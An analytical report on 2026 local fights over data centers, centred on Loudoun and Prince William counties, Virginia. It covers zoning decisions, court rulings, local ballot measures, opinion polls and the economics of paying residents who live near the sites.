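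If either company successfully challenges its denial, a court would usually send the application back to the board or order it to allow a reasonable use, rather than award hundreds of millions of dollars. To win damages, a company generally has to prove a constitutional violation, such as the county taking its property without payment or denying a permit because the company refused an unlawful condition. Quantum Park still has an approved campus, which makes it hard to argue that the county took its property. Ox might have a better argument if its land is worth little without a substation. The amounts the companies are seeking are opening demands, and no court has ruled on them.

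Until recently, local governments in Northern Virginia treated substations as routine utility projects, according to Venable's *Powering Data Center Growth* (2026), so developers had little reason to expect such fights over them. Fairfax now also requires larger setbacks and more screening for substations. Umstattd expects more lawsuits against Loudoun, partly because an attorney for several data center companies has requested all of the board's emails on the subject.

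### Prince William and the Digital Gateway

The zoning fight over Virginia's Digital Gateway began in late 2020, when landowners along Pageland Lane in western Prince William County approached supervisors about selling their property to data center developers, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). The plan grew to 22 million square feet of buildings on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. Broadband Breakfast's *Yearslong Data Center Dispute Heads to Virginia Supreme Court* (2026) reports that two developers, QTS and Compass, planned 37 data centers and 14 substations.

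County officials estimated that the project would bring in $400 million a year in tax revenue, according to The Washington Times (2025). That is not far below the $465.9 million that all of Prince William's data centers paid in 2025. In November 2022, after an all-night hearing, the board changed the county's long-term plan to allow data centers there. In December 2023, it approved the rezonings the developers needed to build.

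Residents and battlefield groups sued over a large data center project in Virginia. The trial court found that the county had not met the state's requirements for public notice before the hearing, according to *Data Centers in Court* (2026), a survey by the law firm WilmerHale, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the project was bad for the area. Bloomberg Government's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) traces the problem to newspaper advertising. The county and the companies argued that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, and two earlier suits over the project had failed.

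A three-judge panel of the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously ruled against the Prince William County data center project on 31 March 2026. Compass abandoned its share, more than 800 acres. QTS appealed to the Virginia Supreme Court, then dropped the appeal at the start of July, according to Soisson (2026), in *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*.

The judges were enforcing notice rules, so their rulings are no guide to whether 22 million square feet of data centers belonged beside a battlefield, though the case is often described as a victory for residents over data centers. The error was fatal mostly because a new board took office in January 2024. A county can normally advertise again and repeat the vote, but in this case different supervisors would have voted. The 2022 change to the long-term plan still stands, and a future board could use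 it to support another rezoning of the same land.

In July 2026 the Prince William County board considered a much larger project, the Dulles South Innovation Center. It would have put 43 million square feet of data centers on nearly 2,000 acres near the Loudoun border, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*. All of Loudoun's data centers together occupy almost 50 million square feet. After a five-hour hearing, the board voted 8 to 0 against changing the long-term plan for the site, which is mostly farm and forest land.

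Scaling up the county's estimate for the Digital Gateway suggests that Dulles South would have generated about $780 million a year in tax revenue. No other vote in Northern Virginia has turned down so much potential revenue. But the county would have collected it only after many years of construction, and only if Dominion could supply power to a campus almost as large as Loudoun's whole cluster. A supervisor who doubted the revenue would ever arrive could vote no without deciding how much noise or lost farmland it was worth.

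Ending automatic approvals was probably a harder choice, because it affected buildings that developers could realistically start soon. For years Prince William had encouraged data centers to cluster in its Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District, where developers could build them by right, and in 2019 it allowed denser building there. The Board of County Supervisors began the change in June with *Res. No. 26-374* (2026) and voted unanimously in September to end automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). Loudoun had made the same change 18 months earlier. Both counties now vote on each new project individually.

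### Costs, revenue and the next election

The boards' recent votes fit two explanations. Supervisors may have learned more about the costs, since JLARC's study, the noise complaints and the power shortage all became public within a few years. Or they may be responding to angry voters, as politicians might even if the costs had not changed. Both explanations predict more votes against data centers, so vote totals alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

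In Prince William County, the Democratic majority on the board supported the Digital Gateway in 2022. In July 2023, all the Republicans voted to pause most land-use decisions between that November's election and the arrival of the new board, and all the Democrats voted against the pause, according to *Prince William County Board Defeats Measure to Pause Land-Use Projects* (Massimo, 2023). Votes that follow party so closely are poor evidence that each member weighed the costs independently. By 2026 the split had closed, and the board was voting unanimously against the industry.

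Supervisor Jeanine Lawson, who proposed that pause, argued that the board should avoid controversial votes when "some of us may be heading out the door" (FOX 5 DC, *Controversial data center debate continues*). The board approved the Digital Gateway rezonings during the weeks her pause would have covered. Departing members no longer faced reelection, so the approval is consistent with voters being the main restraint on supervisors. But this is a single case, and the members had supported the project for years before the election.

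A better test would compare supervisors who plan to run again with those who do not, across many projects. It would also need to account for district, because a supervisor usually hears most from the people who live beside a site. The votes would still leave out by-right buildings, which no board voted on, and projects that companies withdrew, such as Amazon's in Ashburn.

It is also easy to overstate how much a county loses by voting to delay data centers. If each of Loudoun's 33 active applications were for one typical building, delaying them all for a year would cost the county about $240 million once. But some of the applications are for substations, and a new data center can wait up to seven years for power. When that wait is longer than the delay in approval, the county loses nothing, and the vote is weak evidence of what the supervisors would give up.

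All nine seats on Loudoun County's Board of Supervisors are up for election on 2 November 2027. A full 12-month pause would end about two weeks later, so supervisors could run for re-election without having to vote on most of the pending applications.

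## What polls and ballots show about public acceptance

Loudoun's voters will judge their supervisors in November 2027, but residents of several dozen other places have already voted directly on data centers. Voters had decided 47 local measures in 2026 by 13 November, according to McCauley of Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan website that tracks elections. Supporters of tighter limits won 46. Clarksville, Arkansas, has since approved the two ordinances that finance its data center, bringing the total to 49 measures, three of them wins for development. Two more towns vote later in December: Hollis, Maine, on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on data centers that need 25 MW or more.

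Most of these votes came on 3 November, when voters decided 41 measures. Ballotpedia (2026) reported that they had decided four by 11 August.

### The ballot record

The restrictions vary widely in strength. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, lists five full bans in California, Florida and Ohio, twelve partial bans in Kansas, Maine and Ohio, three six-month moratoria in Maine, and two votes in Illinois that only expressed opposition. Other places tightened their zoning or required a public vote on projects that would use more than a set amount of land, electricity or water.

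Most of the margins were wide. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of votes went against data centers, based on a count made the day after the election.

| Place | Question | Result | Side that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Must voters approve tax districts worth over $10 million? | 66% yes | Limits |
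| Wrightstown, Wisconsin | Should the village support utilities and other services for a large data center? | 87% no | Limits |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Must large projects go through an outside review and a hearing? | 76% no | Development |

The Port Washington figures come from Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and the Wrightstown figures come from NBC26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say no to data center development*. Voters who are unsure about a ballot question often vote no. That tendency can't explain both results, because opponents of data centers needed a "no" in Wrightstown and a "yes" in Port Washington, and they won both.

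Trackers disagree on the total number of ballot measures. *Data Centers on the Ballot*, by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, counts 45 for the election, including agreements with developers and advisory questions as well as bans. Harwood was the only exception on 3 November in both trackers.

### Who gets to vote

Ballot measures are most likely where opponents are organized enough to collect signatures. Mahoney reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of November's measures. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents needed about 5,000 signatures to force a vote and collected about 2,800. In Frederick County, Maryland, they needed 15,611 and collected 21,029 valid ones.

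This filter can produce lopsided ballot results from an evenly divided public. Suppose opposition to data centers ranges evenly from 30 to 70 percent across 1,000 towns, with an average of 50. If petitioners get a vote only where at least 60 percent of residents agree with them, 250 towns will vote, and opponents will win all of them with an average of 65 percent.

The results are also not independent of each other, because roughly half of the November measures were in Ohio. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that 21 Ohio municipalities had measures and that a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped leaders in many of them draft the language.

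State and local law also affects which disputes reach the ballot, sometimes to the disadvantage of data center opponents. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data center. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, called about 2,800 signatures invalid because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Virginia was not among the ten states with measures on 3 November, so that day's results include no votes from Loudoun County.

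### What the polls found

Polls do not depend on residents petitioning for a vote, and they also show opposition. In March 2026, Gallup asked adults whether they favored "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 48 percent were strongly opposed, 23 percent somewhat opposed, 20 percent somewhat in favor and 7 percent strongly in favor. Fortune (2026) reports that 53 percent in the same survey opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and that opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001.

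Opposition has also grown quickly. In mid-August, a poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro, the data service of the energy news outlet Heatmap, found that 75 percent opposed a data center near their community. Strong support had fallen from 13 percent to 4 percent in a year, according to TechRadar. The 75 percent is close to Mahoney's 77 percent for the ballots, so the petition filter probably did not inflate the November margins by much, though it may explain why so few places voted the other way.

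The Pew Research Center asked about particular effects of data centers twice in 2026, and *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares the answers.

| Share who call data centers "mostly bad" for | January | August | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
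| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Pew surveyed 8,512 adults the first time and 10,548 the second. With samples that large, chance accounts for only a point or two, so all five increases are real changes in opinion. The last row is surprising because a fifth of Americans think data centers are bad for local tax revenue, yet Loudoun expects nearly $1.3 billion from them this fiscal year. Those respondents may have tax breaks like Little Rock's in mind. In January, only 23 percent saw a good effect on tax revenue, the main benefit to host counties, and 12 percent saw a bad one, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*. Most people gave neither answer.

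An NBC exit poll cited by Whalen found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, and the figure does not separate voters who like data centers from those who don't.

### How much the wording matters

In March 2026, Gallup found that 71 percent of respondents opposed a local data center. A survey that ended the same month found 49 percent opposed, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, and Annenberg's figure reached 61 percent four months later. Annenberg's lower March figure probably reflects a neutral answer that more people could choose, whereas only about 2 percent of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion. Gallup's question also mentioned artificial intelligence. These differences make the levels hard to compare across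 pollsters, so the trend within one pollster's series is better evidence.

Public support also depends on what a data center is for. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,007 adults online from 8 to 12 August 2026 for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored form of development* reports that a majority support building data centers when the stated purpose is online banking, although the noise and power lines would be much the same. Seb Wride of Public First concludes that the opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general" rather than ordinary local resistance to a large building. This explanation is persuasive because opinion moved quickly in 2026, while the physical effects of data centers changed much less between January and August.

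Gallup's question gave no distance and did not mention power bills or taxes, so one respondent may have pictured a building across the street and another a campus beyond the highway. Most of the 71 percent would never hear a data center, since JLARC found noise problems at about a tenth of Virginia's sites and the typical large data center of 2026 has only 32 homes per square mile around it. A survey could measure the effect of distance by telling half its respondents that the site is half a mile away and the other half that it is ten miles away. It could test the effect of taxes by telling some respondents that the site would cut their yearly tax bill by $500.

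Boulder City, Nevada, held a ballot question on allowing data centers in the Eldorado Valley, a stretch of desert outside town. The question apparently failed, since Harwood's was the only pro-development result in the country by 13 November. This hints that distance from town may not be enough to win voters' approval.

### Who opposes data centers

Annenberg found that majorities of Democrats (69 percent), Republicans (54 percent) and independents (53 percent) opposed local data centers. Opposition was highest among people under 30, at 70 percent, and lowest among people over 65, at 57 percent. It is unusual for young people to be more opposed to a new technology than older people.

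Heatmap Pro's August poll also found broad opposition. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition exceeded support by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents, 75 among Democrats and 63 among rural voters. Independents were much more hostile than Republicans in this poll, but the two groups had similar views in Annenberg's. Differences between subgroups are less reliable than the overall result because each subgroup is smaller than the full sample.

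Pew Research Center's January survey suggests that learning more about data centers may not win people over. *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* reports that 67 percent of adults who had heard a lot about data centers called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. Supporters of the industry sometimes blame opposition on ignorance, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* did find in June that most people know little about data centers. Hearing more may make people more critical, but people already worried about their bills may also read more about data centers.

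Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people raised utility bills and data centers in almost every doorstep conversation. Mahoney traces much of the national movement against data centers to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought xAI's turbines, and to an older complaint that polluting industry ends up in Black neighborhoods.

### What would residents accept?

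If data centers are worth as much as their owners claim, the owners could pay the neighbors and still profit. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) describes a test of this idea. In early to mid October, a Heatmap survey of 2,500 registered voters asked whether there was a one-time cash payment people would accept in exchange for a data center near them, with the option to answer that no amount was enough.

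Over half chose that answer. Among the rest, the median figure was around $10,000, but the average was $146,000 because some people entered $999,999, the form's maximum. If the others averaged about $20,000, roughly one in eight of those who named a price must have entered the maximum.

The $10,000 figure is the median among respondents who would accept a payment, and they were fewer than half of the total. About half of them wanted more than $10,000, so an offer of that amount would satisfy about a quarter of voters. Based on these answers, no payment could win a majority.

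Economists call the smallest payment that would leave a resident as well off with the data center as without it the resident's *willingness to accept*. *Willingness to pay* is the most that the same resident would give up to keep the data center away. Suppose a household's wellbeing is ln(y) − h, where y is its yearly income and h is the harm from the hum. The household earns $100,000, and the hum is as bad as losing a fifth of that:

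ln(100,000 − 20,000) = ln(100,000) − h

ln(100,000 + 25,000) − h = ln(100,000)

The household would pay up to $20,000 a year to avoid the hum but would need $25,000 a year in compensation to put up with it. The figures differ because an extra dollar is worth less to a household the more money it has. For a harm worth 1 percent of income, the figures are almost equal, at $1,000 and $1,010.

The gap between what people would accept to give something up and what they would pay to get it is usually much bigger in real life than income alone can explain. In laboratory experiments, people who own a coffee mug typically ask about twice what others will pay for an identical one, because giving something up hurts more than gaining it pleases. Sleep and a quiet garden are also harder to replace than a mug, which can widen the gap.

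Whether to measure what residents would pay to keep a data center out or what they would accept to allow one depends on who holds the right. While Loudoun County allowed data centers by right, developers were entitled to build, and neighbors could have kept the land empty only by buying it. Now that the county board must approve each data center, residents have some power to refuse, and developers have a reason to ask what they would accept. The same family can put a very different value on its quiet under each rule.

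Surveys also overstate refusals somewhat, because respondents give up no real money by saying no. Some of the people who said no amount was enough were probably objecting to the idea of a price rather than estimating what they would accept.

Residents have raised that objection to real offers too. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint proposed paying residents $10,000 each over a data center project linked to Amazon, and residents compared the offer to a bribe. A cash offer can shift people's attention from whether a project is good for the town to whether they should sell their vote, and they may also wonder what harm would justify such a sum. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee saw this in a Swiss village that was a candidate for a nuclear waste site in 1993. About half of the residents they surveyed said they would accept the site, but only about a quarter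 did once the question included a yearly payment.

Compensating the nearest households would add little to the cost of a data center. A typical new site has about 32 homes per square mile around it, or about 100 homes within a mile. Paying each of them $146,000 would cost about $15 million, or 0.2 percent of the price of Clarksville's $6.6 billion project. Even $1 million each would be only 1.5 percent. But those 100 households can't consent for the county's thousands of other voters, who may object to higher power bills or to AI itself.

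### Trump's "data center dividend"

On 21 October 2026 President Donald Trump posted that companies that want popular data centers should "pay the community, and/or individuals within the community, a 'dividend'". The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a technology think tank, had earlier promoted the idea, which is modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund. The fund sends residents checks from the state's oil, gas and mineral royalties.

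A developer's one-time payment to the people near one site is only loosely comparable to Alaska's annual payments, and is closer to a settlement. Alaska pays everyone in the state out of resources the state owns, and the payment does not depend on anyone agreeing to live beside a well.

Heatmap's poll supports the conclusion that a dividend of the size developers have offered would not have persuaded most voters. The evidence is thin for Heatmap's broader judgment that the proposal "appears to have backfired", which it based on the Democrats attacking data centers and winning the midterms. The survey finished before Trump's post of 21 October, so it measured what voters thought of payments, not how they reacted to that post. Many other things also affected the election.

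Counties like Loudoun can answer that they already pay residents a dividend through lower taxes, which residents don't notice because they never see the higher bill they would otherwise get. The average Loudoun homeowner would owe about $1,900 more a year at Arlington's tax rate. If data centers explained that whole difference and it lasted indefinitely, it would be worth about $38,000 today at a 5 percent discount rate, nearly four times the median sum in Heatmap's poll. Data centers probably explain only part of the difference.

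A visible check would solve that problem but look like a bribe. An annual rebate on every household's tax bill, labeled as data center revenue, might avoid both problems. A supervisor in Louisa County has argued for rebates, though for other reasons.

### Counting the places that said no

Published counts of local restrictions differ by a factor of about ten. Heatmap Pro counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers by August 2026. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified 54 local moratoria in a report of 29 July, according to S&P Global (2026). Both counts can be right, because the smaller one covers only moratoria, which are temporary, while Heatmap Pro's covers restrictions of every kind. Neither includes Loudoun's pause, which came later.

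At least 15 states have also considered statewide moratoria, and in July Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first to impose one on the largest data centers. Montgomery County, Maryland, unanimously approved an 18-month moratorium. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for developers, argues that broad moratoria send investment to places with more predictable rules. That is likely for any one county, so a county's refusal does little to reduce the number of data centers nationwide.

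Counts of blocked projects are less certain than counts of ordinances. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Those sums are announced costs, which companies have reasons to round up, and a delayed project may still open. A company's reason for dropping a project is also hard to establish, since a power shortage can end one too.

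### Places that said yes

Harwood has about 940 people and lies ten miles from Fargo. The Texas company Applied Digital broke ground there in September 2025 on a data center that Oracle will use. Residents learned of the project about three weeks before the groundbreaking, according to Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign for the ballot measure. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mayors of Harwood and Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements in July. Applied Digital says it held town halls and other meetings beyond what the law requires.

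The vote was a poor test of whether Harwood wanted a data center. The measure would not have affected Applied Digital's existing project. It would have required an outside technical review, a public hearing and written findings for future large projects of any kind. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed it because the requirements "would have been financially burdensome to a city our size", Greenwood reports. A resident who disliked the data center could have voted no because of that financial burden.

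Clarksville, which had lost two factories, is a better example of consent, though its residents voted only on the financing of a campus already under construction. A vote against the company would not have stopped the data center in either Clarksville or Harwood, which may be why voters in both places sided with the company when votes elsewhere in the country went against data centers.

Loudoun accepted far more data centers than either town, over a longer period, without a referendum. Under by-right zoning, developers could build without asking residents, and by the time opposition spread, the county had come to rely on the tax revenue.
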